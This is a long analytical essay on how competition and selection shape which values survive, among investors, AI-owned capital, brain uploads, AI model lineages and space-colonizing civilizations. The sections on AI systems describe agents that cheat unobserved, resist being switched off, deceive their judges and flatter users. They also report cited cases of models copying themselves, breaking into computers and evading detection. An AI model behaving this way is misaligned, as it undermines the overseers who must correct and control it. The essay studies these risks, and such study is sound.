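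If an investor gives away 1% of her wealth every year and otherwise lives like her rivals, her wealth relative to theirs halves about every 69 years. If she pays for the gifts by spending that much less on herself, her wealth keeps up with theirs. Refusing to buy tobacco shares slows the growth of her wealth only to the extent that she can't find equally good investments elsewhere. Believing that prayer cures illness doesn't reduce her wealth unless she bets on it.

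Concern for future people may even be an advantage, as in Hansson and Stuart's model, because it gives its holder a discount factor close to 1. This fits the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values can copy any competitor's strategy. But the competition in these models never ends, so an altruist who matches a miser's saving rate for centuries still starts to fall behind when she begins spending her money on the people she meant to help. The values at greatest risk are those that require continual spending, such as supporting an orchestra or feeding the hungry this year.

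### Heirs

Real investors die, and the index applies to a family only if each generation has the same patience and judgement as the last. Suppose a thousand patient families each have a 10% chance per generation of producing an heir who spends the whole fortune. After ten generations, about 350 of the fortunes remain. If generations last thirty years and the discount factors are those in the coin example, each surviving fortune has grown more than 10,000-fold relative to those of less patient families. Every family is certain to fail eventually, as are the gamblers who bet everything, but the last of the thousand would probably survive for about two thousand years, and over any shorter period the patient families would seem to have won.

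Dividing an estate reduces each heir's fortune but not the family's total. If two people of equal wealth marry and have three children, each child inherits two thirds of what each parent had, but the family keeps its share of the economy if all three save as their parents did. Division therefore weakens the argument if it is about individuals, but not if it is about lineages. A tax that takes the same percentage of everyone's wealth leaves relative fortunes unchanged, unless the government pays the money out again, but a tax whose rate rises with wealth can cancel the advantage of saving.

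Founders can try to control their heirs through family trusts, which can pass on wealth without letting descendants spend it quickly. This transmits thrift more faithfully than upbringing alone. Some owners could once bind their land to a line of heirs who were not allowed to sell it, but most Western countries abolished this arrangement one or two centuries ago.

### If AI did most of the work

At present, wages limit how far these processes can go. A family that spends its whole fortune can start again by working. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that wages have also restrained inequality. When the rich accumulate more capital, they say, each additional machine is worth less because there are too few workers to use it, so returns on capital fall and wages rise. They think this is why Thomas Piketty was wrong about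 the past when he argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow unless wars or other shocks interrupt it.

They expect him to be right once AI and robots can replace human labour throughout the economy. Adding machines would then no longer lead to a shortage of workers, so capital owners' share of income, historically between 20% and 40% in rich countries, would approach 100%. In the United States, wealth is much less equally distributed than income. On the Gini index, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75, and ownership of public shares about 0.9 or more.

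That alone would make incomes very unequal, but the inequality would be stable if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Trammell and Patel doubt that they would, because the rich have usually saved at a higher rate and can also invest in private companies, whose share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% recently. Wages would no longer offset small differences in saving and returns, so these would compound, and a family that spent its capital could hardly ever recover.

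Trammell and Patel conclude that most wealth would eventually belong to people who started out rich, saved the most, invested roughly according to the Kelly criterion, and could commit themselves and their heirs to continuing this. Families with many children would not end up with most of the wealth, because each child would inherit a smaller share of the estate. But if governments used taxes to cap inequality permanently, large families could win, because numbers could still accumulate when wealth could not.

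Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital, which would have to be international because robot factories could be built anywhere. They also consider a legal minimum on spending, which would stop the wealth of the thriftiest from outgrowing everyone else's. The economist Tom Holden suggested taxing consumption instead. In a note added later, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving, but they argue that ownership of capital would still become completely concentrated if large investors earn higher returns.

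*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) challenged the essay's claims that labour's share of income would fall to zero and that a global capital tax would be essentially the only remedy for extreme inequality. If some work remained that only people could do, or that customers wanted people to do, wages would continue to limit the concentration of wealth.

*Dos Capital*, by the blogger thezvi, grants that the conclusion of the essay it criticizes follows from the premises, but rejects several unstated premises. Among these are that humans will remain the main owners of capital and that the law will protect property of any size indefinitely. thezvi quotes Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law against a superintelligent AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. This objection applies to every model in this section, because they all assume that wealth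 changes hands only by consent, and patience does not protect capital that someone can seize.

AI systems could also become the main owners without breaking any law. thezvi expects that if AIs may hold property, they will end up with all the capital. One reason, given in a reader's comment under the original essay, is that in a fast transition AIs would know much more than people about which new kinds of capital were worth buying. Another possible reason is that AIs might save more. In Blume's version of the survival index for investors with fixed saving rates, the logarithm of the fraction of wealth saved replaces log β. An AI that reinvested everything would score zero on that term, the highest possible value. If a person made equally good forecasts but consumed 5% of her wealth each period, her wealth would halve relative to the AI's about every fourteen periods, even if the AI were not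 hostile to her.

Even so, if the economy grew fast enough, her share of total wealth might shrink without her becoming poorer. thezvi would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth while others owned galaxies, if political arrangements stayed stable. Patel objects to such inequality even if everyone is rich. thezvi worries that great wealth tends to become political power, which its holders could use to take what the others still have.

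## Copies: selection among uploads and AI systems

An upload is a working software copy of a human mind. Nobody has made one, but whoever could run one could also copy it, and each copy would start with the original's skills, memories and values. Children, by contrast, do not reliably take after their parents, so one careless heir can lose a patient family's fortune. Robin Hanson described an economy of uploads in 1994, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew darker conclusions from the idea ten years later. In such an economy, the natural measure of success is the number of copies. The same measure seems natural for AI systems, which companies copy every day.

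### Hanson's upload economy

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposed that people would learn to scan a brain and run a model of it before they could write an equally intelligent program from scratch. They would need a good model of each small part, such as a cell or a synapse, and a map of the connections. They would not need to understand how the whole brain thinks, just as programmers can move software to a new machine without understanding how it works.

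His example is an uploaded contract lawyer who does not care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. If lawyers' wages are well above that minimum, she agrees even if the copy must repay a loan for its own hardware. More offers follow until wages have fallen to her minimum. Most uploads may refuse such offers, but that makes little difference as long as those who accept are too numerous to agree to keep wages up.

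Suppose a million human lawyers earn $100,000 a year each, and the wage halves whenever the number of lawyers quadruples. An uploaded lawyer costs $10,000 a year to run and will work for that amount, and the number of copies doubles every month. After twenty months there are about a million copies. Less than seven months later there are a hundred million, and the wage has fallen to $10,000. Copying then stops, because another copy would earn less than it costs to run.

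In this example, legal work now brings in $1 trillion a year instead of $100 billion, but all of it pays for hardware and power. The lawyer's hundred million copies save nothing, while the owners of the machines may grow rich. Hanson therefore advised people to hold shares and property as well as skills. Those who did could stop working and still get richer, though they would leave what he called a "rich but marginalized lineage". The winners by number of copies would therefore differ from the winners by share of wealth.

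If the number of copies in a whole economy doubles every month while output doubles every year, income per head falls by 47% a month. An average income of $100,000 drops below $1,000 in a little over seven months. The fall ends when income reaches the cost of running a copy, since uploads who cannot pay for hardware stop running.

These growth rates are only an illustration, and an upload economy might grow far faster. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) cites Hanson's own estimate that it could double every few weeks or less. If output doubled every three weeks and copies every month, income per head would rise. But each copy would then earn more than it cost, so lenders would have a reason to pay for more. The conclusion therefore assumes that anyone may make copies and that factories can build hardware quickly.

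Hanson also assumed that AI would be hard. He developed the scenario in *The Age of Em* (2016), where an "em" is an emulated brain. In a talk on the subject, he said that researchers with twenty years in AI typically told him the field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level abilities in that time, which would leave two to four centuries to go. Progress has been much faster. Companies now sell AI systems that write software, so the economics of copying now applies to AI systems rather than to the emulated human minds Hanson had in mind.

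### Which uploads would spread

Hanson expected low wages to leave an upload population descended mostly from the few early uploads who were capable, would work for the least, and valued life even when it was hard or short. Lenders would speed this up by looking for such people, who would be the most likely to repay.

Attitudes to death would shift too. Suppose a copy has a one-in-ten chance of making a fortune and will otherwise run out of money and lose its hardware. Many people would refuse to create it. Others would compare the loss to forgetting a party, because only the copy's few weeks of memories would disappear. Hanson thought selection would favour the second attitude. Selection would also work against having children, because an adult copy is ready for work at once.

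People who copy themselves for pleasure would not win in the long run, however. Suppose an upload has savings of 1,000 and keeps a hundred extra copies, each of which costs 2 a year more than it earns. Even with interest at 7%, the money would run out in a little over six years and the copies would stop running. An upload who lent out the same sum would by then have about 1,540 to spend on copies that earn at least what they cost. Hanson concluded that selection would favour whatever brings a lineage the highest long-term financial return, including its returns on skills and rest. The number of copies an upload has in the long run would then depend on how well it builds wealth.

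### Is another copy a gain for the person?

Suppose an upload called Ada earns 100 a year and costs 10 a year to run. She agrees to be copied nine times, and competition among the ten cuts the wage to 12 each. The original Ada now has 2 to spare each year instead of 90, and all ten together have 20. By a count of copies, she is ten times as successful. If she regards each copy's life as her own, she has gained a great deal of life but lost some comfort. If she is only the original, she has lost nearly all her spare income to competition from her copies.

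The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character, whatever carries them. On that view a copy may be as good as survival. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third of the main group surveyed accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman notes that the question covers only a copy that replaces the original, so it does not settle whether two copies running at the same time should care about each other as they care about themselves.

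Selection among uploads would occur even if no one had settled whether a copy is the same person as the original. People who regard a copy as themselves would agree to more copies than people who do not, so their view would become common among uploads even if it were false. Its popularity would therefore not be evidence that copying had been good for anyone.

### Clans of copies

Shulman extended the argument by asking which groups of copies would do best. He defined a superorganism as a group of related uploads whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Because people work much better at some moments than at others, an owner could save an upload at its best moment, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this could multiply output several times. An owner could also teach thousands of copies by different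 methods and keep only the ones who learned most.

Uploads who feared deletion would resist all this. But an upload might accept it because she identified with the remaining copies, or for the same reason a soldier dies for a country.

The advantage matters most when wages are already at the cost of hardware. If an ordinary upload produces 10 a year and hardware rents for 10, she can just cover her rent. A clan whose members produce 12 each can offer up to 12 for the same hardware. This pushes the rent above 10, and she can no longer afford the hardware she runs on. So in Shulman's argument the clan becomes the unit that competes, and the value at risk is each person's concern for her own survival.

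Hanson disagreed with Shulman in the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*. Organisms, families, firms and nations all agree more closely on values at small scales than at large ones, which suggests that agreement gets harder as groups grow. A clan that keeps restarting one template also loses what its members learn in different jobs, because their minds may not be easy to merge again. And ordinary contracts could secure most of the gains Shulman described. A copy could agree before it started that it would stop when it could no longer pay, much as farmers have long lived with the risk of starving on their own land.

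Hanson's point about lost learning is strong for work that takes years to master, but weaker for an hour's task, which teaches a copy little that anyone needs to keep. The two accounts also differ in how much of human character would remain. Shulman's clans select for devotion to a group, while Hanson's contracts select for people who keep hard bargains and who may still care about themselves.

### Bostrom's modules

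*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a future in which the unit of selection becomes smaller than a person. Uploads learn to separate parts of a mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts built to a common standard work together better, so they sell better. An upload can then hire an arithmetic module to do her accounts, a language module to put her thoughts into words and an executive module to run her life. More efficient competitors displace uploads who insist on doing these things themselves.

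The arithmetic module is very fit if fitness means number of copies, since billions of customers use it. But it may be no more conscious than a pocket calculator. Bostrom imagined a rich and technologically advanced society that contained no one whose welfare mattered. He compared its complex structures to corporations, which people close down without remorse because a corporation feels nothing apart from the people in it. He would not object to replacing neurons with silicon if the new minds were conscious and could fare well or badly.

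He allowed that the most efficient grouping of abilities might be about the size of a human mind, for example if a mathematics module worked well only with a language module fitted to it. But he saw no good reason to be confident of this. Human minds may be efficient only given the limits of neurons, and those limits disappear once modules can exchange large amounts of data.

In his second scenario the workers remain conscious but have no fun. Humour, sport, friendship and love helped our ancestors reproduce, but they might not help uploads compete. The fittest workers might do only repetitive drudgery to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

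One hopeful reply is that even ruthless competitors would keep some play because it advertises their quality, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubted this because most such displays in nature serve to attract mates, which uploads would not need. An auditor could also inspect an upload directly, as lenders today look at bank statements rather than expensive watches. And many costly displays are worthless to anyone else, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs destroyed their own wealth.

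### Why the present is unusual

Bostrom calls the mismatch behind Hanson's dream time "evolutionary disequilibrium". Few people today try to have as many offspring as possible, which would mean donating to a sperm or egg bank. Human reproduction is also slow, since a couple can have at most about one child a year and a child takes over a decade to mature. These two factors explain why economic growth could outpace population growth for two centuries. Bostrom (2009) put growth at about 3% a year for the world economy and just over 1% for population, so income per head rises by about 2% a year.

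Uploading would remove two limits on population growth, because some people would want many copies of themselves and a copy needs no childhood. If a welfare programme promised every upload a minimum income and let uploads copy themselves freely, it would go bankrupt however fast the economy grew. Richer uploads could also buy more descendants directly, which would restore the link between wealth and family size that broke in modern Europe.

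### Two ways to be outcompeted

Bostrom called agents who keep consciousness and worthwhile interests "eudaemonic agents." Rivals could outcompete them by taking all their resources or merely by reducing their share of total resources.

He thought losing share would be a disaster too, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. But he did not think this was true of every loss of share. Robots that felt nothing and owned property might increase total wealth so much that eudaemonic agents had more than before, despite holding a smaller fraction. His argument therefore depends on how much eudaemonic agents end up with compared with what they could have had, which their share alone does not determine.

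### Why Bostrom wants a single decision-maker

Bostrom saw only two remedies if competition leads to such a future. Society could prevent the harmful types from arising, or it could change which types do best. The first fails because the harmful types already exist. Some people alive now would copy themselves many times and give up all leisure to get ahead, and he saw no decent way to remove them.

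The second remedy would change the rewards, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing whole, conscious minds. The market would not do this on its own, because a million people might each want such minds to exist in the far future and each leave the expense to the others. Eudaemonic agents or their copies might also change their values, and stronger rivals might rob them.

But a country that taxed its most productive workers would fall behind countries that did not. Suppose two upload economies start equal, and the tax slows one from doubling every four weeks to doubling every five. After a year the untaxed economy is six times as large. With growth rates like today's, say 3% against 2.4% a year, the same gap would take about three centuries to open. Leaders who foresaw this might drop the tax before any rival overtook them.

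Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control the process. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a world government, democratic or not, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine, or a shared moral code that includes its own enforcement. Because it would have no rivals, it could adopt policies that reduced output without being outcompeted.

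The weakest step in this argument is the one from falling behind to dying out. A slower economy disappears only if a faster one takes what it has or prices it out, and Bostrom described a case in which neither happens. If minds could prove their intentions, perhaps by letting others scan them, some eudaemonic agents could permanently bind themselves to the coalition that won a war, and their allies could never betray them. But he noted that the winning coalition would itself be a kind of singleton, reached by a destructive and risky route. He also conceded that a singleton could become an oppressive regime that nobody could ever remove.

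Shulman thought that clans of copies would make a singleton easier to build. Two hostile states could staff joint inspection teams with copies of trusted templates and regularly restore the copies to a saved state, so that no inspector carried secrets home. He noted that the same method could staff a police force with one loyal officer for every resident.

### What exact copying leaves for selection

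Copying can make selection much faster. A line in which each woman has two daughters at 25 doubles every 25 years, whereas minds copied monthly could double in number 300 times in that period if there were enough hardware. Copies also inherit values almost unchanged, so the transmission term in the Price equation is close to zero at the moment of copying and does not offset differences in success. Converts could rescue the uncompetitive value, as they did in the first worked example, only if minds changed their values after being copied.

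Exact copying also cuts off the supply of new types. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) gives a version of a theorem of Fisher's for this case. Without mutation, average fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. If equal numbers of copies descend from two templates with fitnesses of 1.0 and 1.1, average fitness starts at 1.05, rises to 1.052 in one generation and keeps climbing towards 1.1. Selection only sorts the existing templates, so the outcome depends on which templates were there at the start.

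Hanson thought that copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs. Suppose one person in a thousand would happily work for the cost of hardware. If fifty people are chosen at random as templates to copy, the chance that at least one is such a person is 5%, rising to over 99% with 5,000 templates. Lenders would not choose at random, so even fifty carefully chosen templates could include several.

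New variation could still arise after copying. Bostrom pointed out that an upload could check a copy against the original before starting it, so random errors need not matter. But copies would keep learning, adding abilities and combining modules from different sources, and nobody could foresee all the results. He suggested that an upload might appoint an earlier copy of herself as guardian, with the right to undo any change she would not have approved beforehand. Shulman's clans would delete members before those members drifted.

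Exact copying and error-checking preserve whatever character the first round of selection leaves in the templates. They keep kind templates kind, but if only tireless and indifferent ones remain, they also prevent kindness from returning by mutation.

### Hendrycks on AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that Lewontin's conditions hold for AI systems themselves, because developers produce many systems with different traits, copy the traits of successful ones, and abandon the rest. He added that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and he doubted that the mechanisms that lead humans to cooperate, such as kinship and reciprocity, would protect people from AIs.

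In Hendrycks's illustrative story, companies give AI agents goals and rules. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first agent's options and more, so it usually does better, and other companies copy it. Managers check less and less of the agents' work, because checking costs money and months pass without a mistake. Agents that persuade people not to switch them off stay in use longer. Since AI generations could take minutes, Hendrycks expected all this to happen far faster than biological evolution. He thought some developers might build altruistic systems, but that others would outcompete them.

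*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the word "selfish" to any trait that expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By that definition, a program is selfish if it helps engineers build a more intelligent successor that they understand less well, even if the program has no desires. Competition could therefore favour "selfish" AI without producing any machine with a drive to survive, and people might still gradually lose control.

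### Domesticated machines

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accepted that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but denied that this is enough to predict which traits will spread. Dog breeding also meets them, yet many breeds have become docile because breeders kill aggressive dogs or keep them from mating. On the usual definition, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. Developers similarly decide which AI systems to build, release and retire, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing in the wild.

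They also borrowed Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit from a few parents, variation arises blindly and in small steps, and no one directs the selection. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from one another, make large planned changes and choose what to keep. A domesticated system isn't necessarily safe, since armies may breed dangerous ones on purpose, but its traits depend on what its breeders want.

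They argued that market competition does not overturn this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying became safer because passengers, regulators and courts punished crashes. Nuclear power also became safer. They admitted that AI has far more uses than a reactor and that engineers understand it less well, but pointed out that breeders succeeded for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

This is a good answer to the claim that natural selection must produce machines with a will to live. It is a weaker answer to the story of the careless company, because the breeders in that story want results and do not look closely at how they get them. Suppose agents that cheat when no one is watching win 20% more contracts than honest ones, and developers catch and withdraw a tenth of the cheats in each generation. The cheats' fitness relative to honest agents is 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.08, so they spread.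 Developers must catch more than one in six cheats per generation to stop this.

Exact copying helps the developers. If a million copies of one model each have a one-in-100,000 chance of exposure, someone will almost certainly catch at least one, and a developer that is willing to act can then withdraw the model itself.

In Harris's model, AIs design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each line receives. A program's own fitness matters less than that of the programs it designs. Suppose one program has a fitness of 4 but designs successors with a fitness of 1, and another has a fitness of 2 and always copies itself exactly. After ten generations, the first line has grown fourfold and the second 1,024-fold. Average fitness need not rise, but it approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has some minimum chance of producing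 a line just like itself.

If deceiving human judges adds to a program's fitness, selection in this model favours deception along with real ability. Harris suggests that people might reward performance on well-defined computing tasks instead of their own impressions of a program. That would remove one reward for deception, though an objective test can still leave out what people care about. The model also does not include communication between AIs or how the programs might respond to human behaviour.

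In reply to a similar worry, Boudry and Friederich had argued that a program must already have selfish aims before it would hide them from its breeders. In Harris's model, a program can mislead its judges without having any aims. If it happens to do so, it and its successors get more computing power. This could continue for many generations without any program planning it, provided the judges didn't notice.

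### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the dispute by distinguishing breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They thought some AI research was moving towards ecosystem scenarios. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so many people can copy and modify a model. Users may then select for the ability to hold attention or evade filters, even if the developer selected for docility.

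Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answered that breeding by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops without any central plan, and the variety of their aims made it less likely that every lineage would end up the same. The three had also objected that farm animals were never bred for intelligence, which in AI might erode human control. Boudry pointed to chess programs, which now beat every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. The example is weak, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that writes code and uses the internet has means to resist control.

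In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) stressed that breeders judge a complex system by its behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. They cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which models broke into computers and copied themselves there. They did not attribute the copying to evolution, but they thought it could allow evolution outside human control to begin. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports that the three want AI reproduction to stay under "absolute and complete" central human control.

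Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, found the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague for regulators. They proposed that risk assessments examine the whole system around a model, not only the model, for the conditions for evolution.

### How companies copy AI systems in 2026

A developer trains a model once, at great expense, and saves it as a file. To serve customers, the developer or another company loads the file onto machines and starts as many instances as customers will pay for. An instance may last for only one conversation or task. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler's description of systems made of dozens of models "instantiated on demand, to perform ephemeral tasks".

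Suppose a server costs $20 an hour and can handle a hundred conversations at once, so each costs 20 cents an hour. If customers want a thousand conversations at once and will pay 50 cents an hour for each, the company starts ten servers, since an eleventh would stand idle. If rivals can run the same model, as they can with open weights, the price falls towards 20 cents.

AI instances resemble the uploads in Hanson's economy, where wages fall to the cost of hardware, but an instance earns nothing and does not decide whether to make copies. Customer spending determines how many instances of a model run, and no instance is better off because its model is popular. Selection acts between models, when customers switch to a better one or a developer retires an old one. What carries over to the next model is mostly training methods and data that people have chosen.

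Boudry infers that how well a deployed model deceives people has no effect on its propagation. That is mostly true of a single instance, which ends with its task, but doubtful for a line of models. If users prefer a flattering model and developers train the next one on those preferences, flattery can spread from one model to the next.

The arrangement would break down if copies could get hardware that nobody had agreed to give them. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", and agree with Hendrycks that selfish machines would be likely to evolve if it went on for many generations. A reader commenting on Boudry's second essay pointed to a recent incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and set up a swarm of short-lived computing environments to avoid detection. Running programs on someone else's machines is not yet leaving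 descendants, and a feral line would also need to keep finding new hardware as owners discovered the theft.

Boudry thinks feral AI will probably appear, by accident or through malice, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. But he accepts a warning from Müller and his co-authors that imperfect containment is like the overuse of antibiotics, because any measure that removes most of the copies leaves the ones best able to evade it.

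## Speed of expansion: selection at the edge of space colonization

In arguments about space colonization, the unit of selection is usually a colony together with its descendant colonies, and fitness is measured by how fast that line spreads. Stars have no owners yet, so whoever reaches one first could use its energy and matter. Lotka's condition, a supply of energy that living things have not yet tapped, therefore holds there on an enormous scale. A feral line of AI systems on Earth, by contrast, would have to keep finding new machines as owners removed it from the old ones.

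### Seeds and oases

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) tries to explain why astronomers have found no sign of alien civilizations. Some astronomers had already argued, more hopefully, that selection favors ethical or peaceful civilizations. Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that the distances between stars confine each civilization to a finite home, so only those that give up material growth survive, and "highly ethical and spiritual" ones end up filling the galaxy. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive civilizations do not last long once they have weapons that could destroy them.

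These astronomers measured success by whether a civilization survives at home, while Hanson measured it by whether colonists reach new places. Both could be right at different stages, since a civilization has to survive its own weapons before it can launch anything, but its colonies may still race each other afterwards.

In Hanson's model, an oasis is a place rich in resources, such as a star, surrounded by almost empty space. A seed is a probe that flies to an oasis and builds a colony, which later launches its own seeds. Many seeds fail on the way or hit dust. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, because intruders travel at a large fraction of the speed of light and can't be stopped. The first seed to land therefore keeps it. Hanson also assumes that technology has stopped improving and that all oases are alike.

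### The fastest speed that a line can keep up

Let s be the time a colony grows before it launches seeds, x the distance each seed flies and v its speed. One generation then takes T = s + x/v, if the time needed for stopping counts as part of s. Let R be the resources the colony has by launch, C the cost of a seed, and A the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive. The number of seeds a colony can expect to arrive is

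G = R / (C × A)

At the leading edge, where every oasis ahead is empty, Hanson's condition is

maximize x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

Colonists choose how long to wait, how far and how fast their seeds fly, and how sturdy to make them. They advance as fast as they can without dying out.

Hanson argues that the front is stable only when no group can go faster without shrinking. At that point, an average of one seed per launch site survives to found a colony. If each colony at the front instead had two successors on average, its members could leave a little earlier or fly a little further and still keep up their numbers, even though fewer seeds would arrive. Any group that did this would pull ahead and become the new front.

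Every line that stays at the front averages one successor per colony, as would a slower line that just replaced itself. The two differ only in speed, so counting offspring cannot identify the winners.

In this made-up example, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and nine in ten are lost every ten light-years. A colony can build 10 seeds after one century. That number grows a thousandfold in each of the next two centuries, but only tenfold in the fourth.

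| Wait before launch | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives | Time per generation | Speed of the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 10 | 10 light-years | 120 years | 8.3% of light speed |
| 200 years | 10,000 | 40 light-years | 280 years | 14.3% |
| 300 years | 10 million | 70 light-years | 440 years | 15.9% |
| 400 years | 100 million | 80 light-years | 560 years | 14.3% |

The colonists who wait 300 years win. They leave as their growth starts to slow, which Hanson showed is the best policy when the risk per light-year is constant. He inferred that colonists with these preferences would not leave the solar system in earnest until growth here began to slow. He also found that a million sturdy seeds, with half the risk per light-year, are worth a trillion ordinary ones.

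Suppose one line of colonies spends nine tenths of its wealth on art before launching. After 300 years it has a million seeds, reaches 60 light-years, and advances at 14.3% of light speed. It is only a tenth slower than the leaders, because having a tenth as many seeds shortens each hop by just 10 light-years. But when the leaders have gone 10,000 light-years, this line is about 1,000 behind, and most of the good stars in between have owners.

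### Behind the front

Bad luck puts some colonies behind the front, and most of the settled volume ends up there. Hanson asked how colonists there would behave if they valued each landing only for the descendants it led to. Far from the origin, where the wave has settled into a steady shape, the value of a landing depends on its position relative to the front, not on its date. Colonists then have what Hanson calls infinite patience about any investment whose returns keep up with the wave. They value a descendant at the front in a million years as much as one at the front today, but they discount returns that fall further behind.

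Colonies behind the front wait longer before launching, and on average more than one of their seeds finds an empty oasis. Each colony delivers more seeds to the next destination than its parent expected to deliver. These colonies have more offspring than those at the front, but each generation is on average further behind it.

Late seeds cannot reliably tell which oases are still free, so some are never settled. Hanson concluded that a region the wave had crossed long ago might hold few colonists, scattered untouched stars like ours, and large amounts of unused resources. Any stragglers would be hurrying to catch up and would have little interest in talking to us.

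### Cane toads

Biologists have measured races of this kind on land. In 1937 Ronald Fisher calculated how fast a helpful gene spreads along a shoreline. Ecologists now use the same formula for a species that invades empty land:

speed = 2√(rD)

Here r is the growth rate of a small population and D measures how widely individuals wander. A species with an r of 1 per year and a D of 100 square kilometres per year advances 20 kilometres a year. A species that grows half as fast but has a D of 300 advances about 24. The second species would therefore reach new territory first, even if the first would outcompete it in an enclosed area.

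In 1935, sugar researchers in Queensland brought about a hundred toads from Hawaii, bred them and released thousands of their young to eat beetles in the cane fields. Benjamin Phillips, Richard Shine and colleagues reported in 2006 that the invasion front was advancing about five times as fast as it had at first. Toads with longer legs moved faster and reached new areas first, and toads at the front had longer legs than those in older populations. Shine, Gregory Brown and Phillips later named the process spatial sorting. The fastest toads of each generation gather at the edge, where the only available mates are other fast toads, and their young inherit the speed. Traits can build up at the edge this way even if they don't improve survival or increase the number of young. Brown and colleagues found severe spinal arthritis in about a tenth of large adults, which they linked to the strain of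 the invasion.

The toads support Hanson's claim that an expanding edge selects for speed, but they also show how the effect can fade. At one site in tropical Australia, the first radio-tracked arrivals travelled more than twice as far in a year as toads tracked there a few years later. Slower toads had caught up and were free to settle among the pioneers. In Hanson's model, the first seed to reach an oasis keeps it, so a slow line that arrives late has much less left to take.

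Fisher's formula also assumes that individuals wander at random. Hanson objected that earlier models of space colonization had borrowed such assumptions from biology. The colonists in his model choose when to leave and how far to go, so they could also choose to copy the fastest competitor.

### Racing first and using the stars later

Carl Shulman built his 2012 reply to Hanson on this possibility. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start colonizing at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could expand as fast as the Locusts until they reached the most distant galaxies, and create good lives afterwards.

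Instructions to create good lives later would barely slow a probe. A probe that can steer between stars and build factories already needs a vast store of data. The instructions might add one part in a billion to that data, and much less to the total mass, so Shulman guessed that they might slow travel by one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had traveled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Random differences in the distances between stars would affect their progress far more.

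In unlimited space, even this gap would eventually let the faster line surround the slower one and take nearly everything beyond. Hanson's conclusion that the slightest disadvantage decides the outcome therefore holds only if the race never ends. But the universe is expanding, and more distant galaxies recede faster, so only those within some billions of light-years are reachable. Shulman inferred that selection has limited time to work.

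His reply protects only values that can be acted on later. If a line of colonies rested for one year in each 440-year generation of the earlier example, it would expand about 0.2% more slowly and be some 23 million light-years behind after ten billion light-years. A civilization that insists on stopping to think, or on leaving stars with native life alone, would also fall behind. One reader asked whether the probes might suffer on the way. Shulman answered that most of a probe would be fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for minds.

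Hanson agreed in a comment that a patient civilization with a large part of the initial frontier could keep a large part of whatever the race left unburned. It would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and use an oasis only once that oasis was too far behind the front to affect it. He thought this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control." Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a person with that much patience.

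### The strategy-stealing assumption

The AI researcher Paul Christiano stated a general form of this reply in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposed that an AI with bad aims controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Jessica Taylor had argued that humans would keep their 99% if they split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. Every group would be in the same position as the AI and so would do equally well.

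The argument works only if each group can copy whatever the AI does. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy the AI might use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a matching strategy that gains about as much flexible influence, which they can decide how to use later. This generalizes Shulman's race, in which the use of the stars is decided only at the end. The name comes from mathematics, where a strategy-stealing argument shows that one player in a game can take over the other's winning plan.

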